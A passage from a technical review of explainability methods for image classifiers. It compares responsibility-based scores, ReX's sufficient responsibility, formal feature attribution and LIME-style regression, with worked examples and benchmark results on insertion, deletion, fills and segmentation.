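A yes-or-no count ignores how far each class score is from the threshold. The masks 110 and 111 have class scores of 5 and 8, and both count as kept. A small change in the threshold can therefore change the ranking of the segments. If it rises from 5 to 6, only the masks 101 and 111 still count as kept, so A and C each become pivotal in half of the contexts and B in none.

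Counting at every threshold recovers the lost information. The class scores in the example are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so each score equals the number of thresholds from 1 to 8 that it reaches. Regression weights are linear in the output, and the weights for the eight decisions must add up to the weights for the class score:

| Threshold | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
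| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3, 4 and 5 (each) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 7 and 8 (each) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Sum over all eight | 4 | 2 | 2 |

A regression weight for the class score is thus a sum of decision counts, each for one threshold. B and C have the same sum, although B has the higher count at a threshold of 2 and C has the higher count at 6. In a real network, the relevant threshold is the score of the highest-scoring other class. This score changes from mask to mask, so a decision count also includes the segments' effects on the other classes.

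### Responsibility

Responsibility measures how close a cause comes to changing the outcome alone. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) presents it as an extension of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which treats causes as all or nothing. The paper uses voting as an example. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

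Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, adapt this to pictures. A segment is a cause of the classification if there is a set of other segments, called a witness, with two properties. Hiding the witness or any part of it keeps the class, and hiding the witness together with the segment loses it. If the smallest witness has k segments, then

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

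A segment that is pivotal in the full picture has k = 0 and a responsibility of 1, and a segment without a witness has a responsibility of 0. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) uses the same formula. It considers causes that need a witness weaker, and notes that the calculation can treat the classifier as a black box.

In the example, hiding any one segment alone does not change the class. Hiding B makes A pivotal, and hiding A makes both B and C pivotal. Each segment becomes pivotal after one other segment is hidden, so all three have a responsibility of 1/2. A is pivotal in three contexts and B and C in one each, but responsibility depends only on the pivotal context closest to the full picture, not on the number of such contexts.

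### How ReX applies it

ReX, the tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) present in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, defines a different quantity. They call it sufficient responsibility. For a given segment, it is

sufficient responsibility = 1 / (size of the smallest minimal sufficient set that contains the segment)

The minimal sufficient sets in the example are {A} and {B, C}. Sufficient responsibility is therefore 1 for A and 1/2 for each of B and C, which breaks the tie.

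The two definitions mirror each other. Call a set of segments contrastive if hiding it loses the class and hiding any smaller part of it does not. The smallest witness for a segment, plus the segment itself, is always the smallest contrastive set that contains the segment, so ordinary responsibility is 1 divided by that set's size. In the example, the contrastive sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. Ordinary responsibility measures how close a segment comes to being necessary, and sufficient responsibility how close it comes to being enough. They give opposite answers when four segments are either all needed or fully interchangeable:

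| Arrangement of four segments | Responsibility | Sufficient responsibility | Share of contexts in which pivotal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four are needed | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Any one is enough | 1/4 | 1 | 1/8 |

The 2026 paper mixes the two. Its definition uses sufficient sets, but its algorithm computes 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pieces that must be hidden for a given piece to become pivotal. This gives A, B and C a score of 1/2 each. In an illustration, two quarters of a picture that are both required get 0.5 each. Those scores fit the definition, but the algorithm would give each quarter 1 if no other combination keeps the class.

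ReX does not start from segments that follow colour or texture. It proceeds as follows:

1. Cut the picture at random into four rectangles.
2. Run the network on the 14 combinations that show some but not all of them, and compute each rectangle's responsibility.
3. Take a combination that keeps the class and cut one of its rectangles into four again, leaving its partners visible. Then do the same for the partners.
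4. Stop when a rectangle has fewer than 10 pixels or all four rectangles have the same responsibility.
5. Divide each rectangle's responsibility equally among its pixels.
6. Repeat with 20 random starting cuts and add up the results for each pixel.
7. Add pixels to a blank picture in order of responsibility until the network assigns the original class, as DeepCover does.

By default, ReX follows only the smallest combination that keeps the class. It cuts the picture repeatedly to reduce the influence of any one division, which LIME cannot do because it segments the picture only once. If an object is exactly in the middle, for example, all four quarters may tie, and ReX has to start again with a different cut.

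The search assumes that the most responsible pixels lie inside the most responsible rectangles. Chockler and colleagues admit that this can fail in principle, especially for images altered to deceive the network, but say they do not encounter it in practice. The averaged map can have several separate peaks. In a photograph of a starfish they found four, each with enough pixels for the network to assign the class from that peak alone. Removing any one of these regions would leave the decision unchanged, so a removal drop measured in decisions would be zero for each.

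### Responsibility of filters

Responsibility can also measure the importance of parts of the network instead of parts of the picture. Debbi (2021), in *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduces CexCNN, which removes filters to measure how much each one matters to the decision. It weights the filters by responsibility and by blame, which averages responsibility over the situations considered possible. It then projects the weighted filters onto the picture. The same ranking can be used to shrink the network by deleting unimportant filters.

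A later method, *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024), measures the filters more directly by removing one filter of the last convolutional layer at a time and recording how much the class probability falls, called counterfactual information. A filter is a cause if removing it lowers the probability at all. Counting these filters would be similar to counting only the supporting units, but the method also keeps the size of each fall.

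Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, object that responsibility counts causes but does not measure how much the output changes. The hidden units of the example network illustrate this. On the full picture, the five supporting units contribute between 1 and 3 points each, and removing any one of them leaves the score at 5 or more. Each becomes pivotal once another suitable unit is removed, so all five have a responsibility of 1/2. Only h5 has a responsibility of 0, because removing it raises the score.

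Responsibility does not solve the problem of duplicate units either. If six copies with a weight of 1/2 each replace h1, each copy becomes pivotal only after two other removals, so its responsibility is 1/3. Their total responsibility is 2, up from 1/2 for h1, although the network computes the same function.

To keep the size of the effect, Xuan and colleagues measure two fractions for any set of filters or image regions:

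necessity = (probability with everything − probability without the set) / probability with everything

sufficiency = probability with only the set / probability with everything

They pick the filters or regions with the highest individual values and compute Shapley values among them, separately for necessity and sufficiency. All others get zero. With class scores in place of probabilities, A and C in the example both score 3/8 on necessity, but A scores 5/8 on sufficiency and C only 1/8. Separate maps for necessity and sufficiency can show this difference, which a single responsibility value would not show. In one of their pictures, of a dog sled, the sled was necessary for the classification and the dog was sufficient.

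### Shares of minimal sufficient sets

Another way to score a segment is to list all minimal sufficient sets and count those that contain it. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, define

formal feature attribution of a segment = minimal sufficient sets that contain it / all minimal sufficient sets

Each segment in the example belongs to one of the two sets, so all three get 1/2. A weighted version adds 1 divided by the set's size, instead of 1, for each set that contains the segment. This gives A 1/2 and each of the others 1/4.

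Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, independently defined the same two measures, but without dividing by the number of sets. They named both after indices of voting power. The Holler-Packel index is the number of minimal sufficient sets that contain a feature, and the Deegan-Packel index is the sum of 1/size over those sets. In the example, the Holler-Packel index is 1 for every segment, and the Deegan-Packel index is 1 for A and 1/2 for B and C. They also defined a responsibility index, the largest 1/size among the sets that contain the feature, which matches ReX's definition.

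The argument for taking the size of sufficient sets into account uses an invented loan program. It approves applicants who are over 20 and need the money for education, who have a credit score above 700, or who have more than 50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who qualifies in all three ways, the Holler-Packel index rates age and credit score equally. But the credit score is enough on its own, while age counts only in combination with the loan's purpose, so the Deegan-Packel index gives credit score 1 and age 1/2.

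Substitutes also inflate the count, even when sets are weighted by size. Suppose that a fourth segment, D, can replace B in the example. The minimal sufficient sets become {A}, {B, C} and {D, C}. C's unweighted share is then 2/3 and A's is 1/3, while their weighted shares are equal. Yet A is sufficient alone and is pivotal in 5/8 of the contexts, compared with 3/8 for C. Many small variants of one sufficient set, such as those in a face divided into many segments, can therefore lower the share of a region that is sufficient alone.

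These papers also define "sufficient" more strictly than DeepCover and ReX do. A set is sufficient only if the class stays the same whatever values all other features take, not just when one particular fill replaces them. This removes the dependence on the fill, but the class must then also stay the same for pictures that never occur in practice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the sets unnecessarily large.

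Biradar and colleagues rely on the stricter meaning when they object that SHAP can give a nonzero score to a feature that belongs to no minimal sufficient set. Suppose a picture has two segments, A and B, and the network assigns "lake" to the full picture, to A alone and to the plain blue fill, but not to B alone. If each segment can only be shown or filled, {A} is the only minimal sufficient set in the strict sense, so B gets 0. The regression weight and the Shapley value are both 1/2 for A and −1/2 for B, because showing B removes the label when A is hidden.

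Whether B's score is an error depends on what a user wants to know. B cannot change the classification while A is visible, so it plays no part in guaranteeing the result. But B is still evidence against "lake", which someone testing how the network would treat a partly covered scene needs to know. ReX's definition instead gives both segments 0, because the blue fill alone keeps the label and the empty set is therefore the only minimal sufficient set.

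### The cost of exact scores

Computing the exact share of contexts in which a segment is pivotal requires testing all 2^d masks, or about 10^18 for 60 segments. But the share is an average, so a random sample of masks gives a good estimate. With 1,000 masks, about 500 show a given segment and 500 hide it. The difference between the fractions of masks that keep the label in these two groups has a standard error of at most about 0.03. That is precise enough to find a segment with a share of 0.75, but not to rank dozens of segments with shares near 0.01.

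Minimal sufficient sets are harder to find, because most random masks show too few segments or more than are needed. Sixty segments can have up to 1.2 × 10^17 such sets. Checking one candidate can also be slow. Chockler and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set is sufficient and minimal is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Testing sufficiency takes one run, but testing minimality may require a run for every subset, because a set that stops being sufficient when one segment is hidden may become sufficient again when a second is hidden. If adding segments to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, one run for each segment in the set is enough.

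ReX avoids the large search by never comparing more than four pieces at a time. The number of runs grows at most in proportion to

2^s × number of pixels × number of starting cuts

where s is the number of pieces per cut. With s = 4 the exponential factor is only 16. The price is that the result depends on which combinations the search followed, and the final set of pixels may not be minimal.

Counting the sets is even harder. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) prove in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* that computing the shares is #P-hard even with a complete list of contrastive sets, and even if each of those sets has just two members. #P-hard counting problems are usually considered harder than NP-complete problems. The list contains all the information needed in principle, because each minimal sufficient set is a minimal choice of segments that includes at least one member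 of every contrastive set.

In that special case, the segments can be drawn as points, with a line for each contrastive set. A minimal sufficient set is then a minimal cover, a set of points that touches every line and from which no point can be dropped. Counting minimal covers is a known hard problem, and the proof shows that anyone who could compute the shares quickly could also count the covers. It takes these steps:

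1. Choose a point and find p, the share of minimal covers that contain it.
2. Make two copies of the drawing, and connect the chosen point in the first copy to every point in the second.
3. Find q, the share of minimal covers of the new drawing that contain the chosen point in the first copy.
4. The number of minimal covers of the original drawing is (1/p − 1) / (1/q − 1).

The example network has the lines A–B and A–C. A belongs to one of the two covers, so p = 1/2. In the doubled drawing, q = 2/3, and the formula gives 1 / (1/2) = 2, which is the correct number.

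Practical methods therefore stop early and compute the shares from the sets found so far. The algorithm of Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey searches for contrastive sets and collects the sufficient sets it finds along the way, because these turn up quickly and differ widely from one another. The later version switches to searching for sufficient sets directly once few turn up this way. Both versions need a complete logical description of the model, and the 2023 paper that introduced the measure applies it to boosted decision trees rather than neural networks. For a large image network, minimal sufficient sets in the strict sense are still mostly a definition to compare other scores with, and ReX and DeepCover use one fill and an approximate search instead.

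## How the resulting rankings compare in tests

Researchers usually test a ranking by hiding or revealing segments in the ranked order and recording how the network's output changes. LIME does well in these tests if it has enough masks, and ReX often does better. Changing the segments, or the fill that replaces hidden ones, can affect the results more than changing the scoring rule. None of the comparisons includes a bare unit count, and most of the tests would put one at a disadvantage.

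### Four kinds of test

A removal test hides segments from the top of the ranking down until the network changes its label. The result is the share of segments hidden, and a lower share is better. The test can also start from the bottom, in which case a higher share is better.

Deletion and insertion curves track the network's output at every step as pieces of the picture are hidden or revealed. Deletion starts from the full picture and hides the most important pieces first, so a good ranking makes the output fall early and leaves a small area under the curve. Insertion starts from a fully hidden picture and reveals the pieces in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area. A random order gives equal areas on average, because the network receives random selections of pieces in both cases. An informative ranking should therefore have a much larger insertion area than deletion area.

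Like DeepCover and ReX, a sufficient-set test reveals pieces from the top of the ranking until the network assigns the original class. The result is how much of the picture had to be revealed. The fourth kind of test compares the top of the ranking with a known cause, such as an object the experimenter pasted into the picture.

The first three kinds of test give the following results for the example network, averaged over tied orders. Each area is the mean class score over the four steps between a hidden picture and a full one.

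| Ranking | Segments removed before the class changes | Insertion | Deletion | Segments needed to keep the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression weight (A, then B and C) | 2 | 4.63 | 3.63 | 1 |
| Removal drop (A and C, then B) | 2 | 4.25 | 3.75 | 1.5 |
| Unit count (C, then A and B) | 2.5 | 3.63 | 4.13 | 2 |

Regression has the best result in every column, tied once with the removal drop, and the unit count has the worst.

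### Why these tests favour regression

The example is not a special case. Suppose that each of d segments adds a fixed amount w to the class score. The segment in position r of the ranking is then visible for d − r + 1 steps of the insertion curve and r steps of the deletion curve. Leaving out the constant part of the score,

insertion total = sum over segments of (d − r + 1) × w

deletion total = sum over segments of r × w

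Ranking the segments by w makes the first total as large as possible and the second as small as possible. For an additive score, the regression weights equal w, so no ranking can beat regression on either curve. The unit count does equally well only if it ranks the segments in the same order.

Suppose a hedge changes 40 units and adds 1 point to the score, while a face changes 5 units and adds 6 points. The count ranks the hedge first because it changes more units, but this ranking scores worse on both curves than one that puts the face first. The curves measure effects on the output, which regression estimates and the count does not, so they are biased towards regression. A test that hid the top segments and counted the changed units would similarly be biased towards the count.

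LIME has a further advantage when the test uses LIME's own fill, because the test pictures then resemble the ones used to fit its regression. Sufficient-set tests similarly favour DeepCover and ReX, which build their rankings from masked pictures that the classifier still assigns to the original class. Tests with a planted cause are less circular, because the experimenter sets the correct answer when making the picture.

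### Scores from inside the network against LIME

Hartley and colleagues ran the removal test on VGG16 and ResNet50 with the ImageNet validation images, and on C3D, a network that recognises actions in video clips. Every method scored the same segments, so differences in segmentation cannot explain the results. The table shows the percentage of segments removed before the network misclassified the input, first for removal starting at the top of the ranking, then for removal starting at the bottom.

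| Ranking | VGG16 | ResNet50 | C3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 34.5 / 34.5 | 40.5 / 40.5 | 25.7 / 25.5 |
| LIME, 50 masks | 13.1 / 60.8 | 15.8 / 68.8 | 12.1 / 42.4 |
| LIME, 100 masks | 9.9 / 66.2 | 12.4 / 73.6 | 9.1 / 47.9 |
| LIME, 1,000 masks | 6.9 / 76.2 | 8.8 / 80.9 | 5.5 / 63.2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 11.4 / 66.6 | 14.9 / 72.0 | 11.9 / 50.0 |
| ReLU activation | 12.6 / 63.7 | 17.7 / 66.3 | 20.9 / 42.3 |

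Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back to the pixels, was the most consistent of the nine internal scores tested. Hartley and colleagues report that for each network at least one internal score beat LIME with 100 masks, but this was true only when segments were removed from the bottom of the ranking. When they were removed from the top, LIME with 100 masks beat all nine internal scores on all three networks.

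The ReLU activation score enlarges the activation map of the last convolutional layer to the size of the picture and adds up the values inside each segment. Like the unit count, it ignores the weights that connect the units to a class, so it gives the same ranking whichever class is being explained. Unlike the count, it does not hide any segments, measures the size of activations rather than the number of units that change, and assumes that a unit responds to the segment at its own position.

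Even so, the score clearly beat a random order on the two image networks, and on VGG16 it slightly outperformed LIME with 50 masks. Activity alone can be a good guide to which segments matter when a photograph has one main object. On C3D, removing the highest-ranked segments first was not much better than removing segments at random. That network compresses 16 frames into two by its last convolutional layer, so the map has to be stretched over time as well as space. The score chose the same top segment as LIME with 1,000 masks for 37 per cent of inputs on VGG16, 28 per cent on ResNet50 and 6 per cent on C3D.

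In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues later scored segments by the mean of their pixel scores instead of the sum. They tested this method with deletion curves on ImageNet and three datasets of birds, dogs and flowers. It beat LIME for every pairing of dataset and network except ResNet50 on dogs. They suggest this exception arose because LIME's segments matched whole dog heads, while SWAG concentrated on eyes and mouths. LIME ran in its original implementation with its own segments, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the scoring rule from that of the segmentation.

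### Varying one step at a time

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, did separate them. They combined different segments, masks and scoring rules into more than 300 procedures and tested these on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with about 49 segments, using AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They measured symmetric relevance gain, which is the average output when the least important parts are removed first minus the average output when the most important parts are removed first. A random order would score about zero.

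The table gives this gain in per cent for three scoring rules. The average drop is the output for the full picture minus the average output when a segment is hidden.

| Masks | Runs | Average drop | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One segment hidden at a time | up to 50 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| One segment shown at a time | up to 50 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| Random, half hidden | 50 | 16.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
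| Random, half hidden | 400 | 22.9 | 24.1 | 22.3 |
| Random, half hidden | 4,000 or 8,000 | 25.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 400 | 9.0 | 15.6 | 17.3 |
| Nearly full and nearly empty first | 4,000 or 8,000 | 14.7 | 18.2 | 18.8 |

Hiding one segment at a time gives the removal drop, so all the rules agree in the first row. The removal drop's gain is about half of what LIME reaches with thousands of random masks. With only 50 masks, LIME does worse than the removal drop because it has to estimate 49 weights and an intercept, so its formula can fit almost every irregularity in the outputs. A simple average over the same 50 masks avoids this problem and does better than both LIME and the removal drop.

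Pihlgren and Främling conclude that the scoring rule has little influence. That fits the results for 400 or more random masks, where the rules differ by at most 1.8 points, but not the results for 50 masks, where they differ by 9.2 points. Their version of KernelSHAP multiplies both the masks and the outputs by the Shapley kernel before an ordinary fit. This in effect squares the kernel, so the scores may not match the Shapley values.

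Averaged over all mask types, the gains depended more on the segmentation than on the scoring rule. Replacing a square grid with SLIC raised LIME's gain from 15.0 to 17.4. On the SLIC segments, the average drop, LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE all had gains between 17.1 and 18.0. RISE scores a segment by averaging the output over the masks that show it. All the procedures faded the fill towards the edges of each segment, and spreading the scores over individual pixels in the same proportions raised LIME's gain further, to 18.2.

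### Sufficient sets in practice

Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with eight other tools on three networks and four picture collections. They extracted a sufficient set from every tool's ranking in the same way. They also divided each curve by the network's confidence in the full picture, so an insertion area can exceed 1 if some pixels lower the confidence and appear late in the ranking. These are the averages for ImageNet:

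| Network | Ranking | Share of pixels needed | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | ReX | 3.3% | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | LIME | 6.5% | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| ResNet50 | GradientSHAP | 28.6% | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| ResNet50 | KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Vision transformer | ReX | 16.9% | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Vision transformer | LIME | 22.5% | 0.73 | 0.17 |
| Vision transformer | GradientSHAP | 38.7% | 0.56 | 0.09 |
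| Vision transformer | KernelSHAP | 54.8% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | ReX | 2.9% | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | LIME | 4.9% | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | GradientSHAP | 13.9% | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | KernelSHAP | 43.6% | 0.40 | 0.41 |

ReX needed the fewest pixels on all three networks. But on the vision transformer, LIME had a higher insertion area than ReX in all four collections, although Chockler and colleagues describe ReX as superior on every measure except deletion. The pixel-by-pixel test suits ReX's fine-grained map better than LIME's ranking, in which all pixels of a segment have the same score.

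KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion areas are almost equal, as one would expect from a random order. The settings are a more likely cause than the one Chockler and colleagues suggest, which is that KernelSHAP is not a natural fit for images. They ran every tool with its defaults, and a regression with too few masks for its number of pieces produces mostly noise. In Pihlgren and Främling's test, with 49 segments and at least 400 random masks, KernelSHAP came within two points of LIME.

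GradientSHAP, which scores single pixels by their gradients, had the best deletion areas but needed far more pixels than ReX or LIME to preserve the classification. Chockler and colleagues reject deletion as a measure of quality because a picture can contain several sufficient sets. ReX had an insertion area of 0.97 but a deletion area of 0.32 on the starfish photograph, which has four such sets, because the classification doesn't change until all four are damaged. The deletion area was 0.10 for a photograph of a bison with one important region. The insertion curve rises once a single sufficient set is visible, so finding the others adds little to the insertion area.

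Sun and colleagues had earlier tested DeepCover against LIME, SHAP and three other tools on VGG16 with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They report that DeepCover needed at most 10 per cent of the pixels to keep the class for nearly 40 per cent of the pictures, twice as many pictures as the next best tool, Extremal. Masking the top 2 per cent of pixels in DeepCover's ranking changed the class in 60 per cent of the pictures, while the same result with Extremal required masking 4 per cent.

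### Planted and outlined causes

The DeepCover study also tested the methods on images where the cause of the classification was known. Sun and colleagues pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 other pictures, keeping only results that two networks classified as "red panda". A method succeeded when the overlap between its top-ranked pixels and the pasted part was at least half of their combined area. DeepCover succeeded in 76.7 per cent of cases, Extremal in 70.7 per cent, RISE in 55.8 per cent and Grad-CAM in none. When the overlap had to be at least 0.7 of the combined area, RISE led with 25.7 per cent and DeepCover fell to 9.8 per cent. The published results for this test do not include LIME or SHAP, so they do not show how counting-based scores compare with regression-based ones when the cause is known.

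The test can also reject a correct ranking. If the network needs only the panda's face, a ranking that picks out the face would overlap too little with the whole pasted part to pass.

Chockler and colleagues added irrelevant black patches to ImageNet pictures, without changing the classification, and measured how much of each sufficient set lay outside the patch. On ResNet50 the share was 97 per cent for ReX, 92 per cent for KernelSHAP and 89 per cent for LIME. If KernelSHAP's order was close to random, its 92 per cent is roughly the share of the picture outside the patch. LIME's sufficient sets would then contain slightly more of the patch than a random selection.

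Comparisons with outlines drawn by people give less consistent results. On ResNet50, 64 per cent of ReX's sufficient set lay inside the outlined object in one collection, compared with 30 per cent for LIME. In another collection, the figures were 62 per cent for ReX and 65 per cent for LIME. As with the doctor's markings in the CLEAR Image study, a low overlap can mean that the ranking is wrong or that the network relies on the background.

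### How much the fill changes

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept LIME's scoring rule and changed only how it hides segments. Their method, layer masking, runs the network on only the visible part of the image. At every layer, it discards the values in the hidden area, pads the edge of the visible area with averages of neighbouring values, and passes a matching mask to the next layer. This avoids an artificial border but requires access to the network's internals.

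They scored 512 pictures with ResNet-50, replaced LIME's top 20 segments with grey, and measured the remaining accuracy. Lower figures are better.

| Fill used by LIME | Quickshift | SLIC | Squares of 16 by 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 57% | 74% | 70% |
| Grey | 35% | 57% | 61% |
| Layer masking | 23% | 41% | 33% |

Layer masking did best even though the test used grey, which should have helped LIME with the grey fill. The fills differed much more in this study than the scoring rules did in Pihlgren and Främling's, although the two studies used different measures.

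The fill used in a test can also distort its results. Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out small squares of the picture in different orders and averaged the accuracy over the whole process. Removing squares at random gave 0.18, and removing the most important ones first gave 0.34. A lower average is better in a deletion test, so the random order scored better. Their explanation is that scattered black squares look like a maze or a crossword, which are ImageNet classes. With layer masking instead of black fill, the random order gave 0.58 and the most important squares first gave 0.48, so the random order no longer scored better. The effect of scattered black fill may partly explain why GradientSHAP's scattered pixels do so well on deletion.

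A network may also recognise a hidden object from its outline. If sunglasses are covered by a black area of the same shape, the network may still recognise them, so hiding them seems to matter less than it should. Sufficient-set tests depend on unusual pictures too. According to *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), virtually every masked picture ReX creates lies outside the range of natural images.

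Inpainting makes the altered pictures more realistic, but the measured gain is modest. *Inpainting Insights* compares ordinary LIME with LILI, a version that fills hidden segments using an inpainting network called LaMa. The test crops the picture to the highlighted region, enlarges the crop and computes

saliency score = ln(cropped share of the picture, at least 0.05) − ln(class probability for the crop)

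A lower score means that a small crop is enough for a confident classification. Over 100 ImageNet pictures, the mean was −1.63 for LIME and −1.82 for LILI with the hidden area widened by three pixels. At equal confidence, LILI's crop would be about 17 per cent smaller. The middle half of the scores spanned more than one unit, so the improvement is small compared with the variation between pictures.

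LILI's rankings were also slightly less consistent from run to run (a concordance of 0.85, against 0.89 for LIME) and took nearly three times as long to compute. LILI's advantage is clearer in individual images where LIME fails. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important segment with any of eight simple fills, including black and several average colours, while LILI ranked it first.

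### How much the segments change

*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) took LIME's segments from SAM (Segment Anything), a model trained to outline objects. It compared SAM with four conventional segmentation algorithms on 100 ImageNet pictures classified by EfficientNetB4, adjusting the algorithms to produce similar numbers of segments, about 21 per picture. Hiding the highlighted segments, at most three per picture, changed the classification in 72 pictures with SAM, 39 with SLIC and 33 with quickshift. Replacing LIME with BayLIME, GLIME or another variant changed these figures by no more than two pictures.

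The SAM explanations covered somewhat more of the picture than the others, which may account for part of the gap. When the network was given only the highlighted segments, the advantage nearly disappeared. It still predicted the class in 77 pictures with SAM, 74 with SLIC and 79 with the watershed algorithm. In a survey, 87 people rated the SAM explanations 4.16 out of 5 on average and the SLIC explanations 3.01. People tend to like outlines that follow objects, so the ratings are weak evidence about what the network used.

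The effect was greater still on scanned documents. Telnoff and colleagues explained a ResNet-50 that sorts documents by type, using LIME with a black fill and different segments:

| Segments | Rank agreement between runs | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Grid of 4 by 4 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
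| Boxes around text | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, plus the rest of the page as one segment | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Quickshift's deletion area is low, but its insertion area is almost the same, so its ranking was hardly better than random. The last row has the best linear fit but the worst deletion area and the second-worst insertion area, so a surrogate that approximates the network relatively well can still rank the segments poorly for these tests. Adding the page background as a segment probably also changed the test, because most of the page then stays black until that segment appears.

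Many pages in the document collection carry identification codes that reveal the page's type, and earlier studies found that networks rely on them. This known flaw allows a partial check of the rankings. In a sample of 60 pages, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first on 15. On those 15 pages, LIME with SLIC ranked the code among the top five segments only five times, and on the other ten its average rank was about 39. SLIC had merged the small code with the paper around it. Choosing the 15 pages by the text-box result favours the text boxes, but the example shows that a scoring rule can miss a cause with one segmentation and find it with another.

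Segments can also be built from the network's own activations. Boubekki and colleagues averaged existing importance scores within such segments, and report that this located birds more accurately when the test required a close match with a box drawn around the bird. In a picture of a woman beside a car, SLIC outlined parts of the woman, while the activation-based segments grouped her with the wheels. The network had learned ten classes, none of them human, so distinguishing her from the wheels would have done little to help it classify images. Because the grouping starts from random centres, it can divide the same picture differently on a second run.
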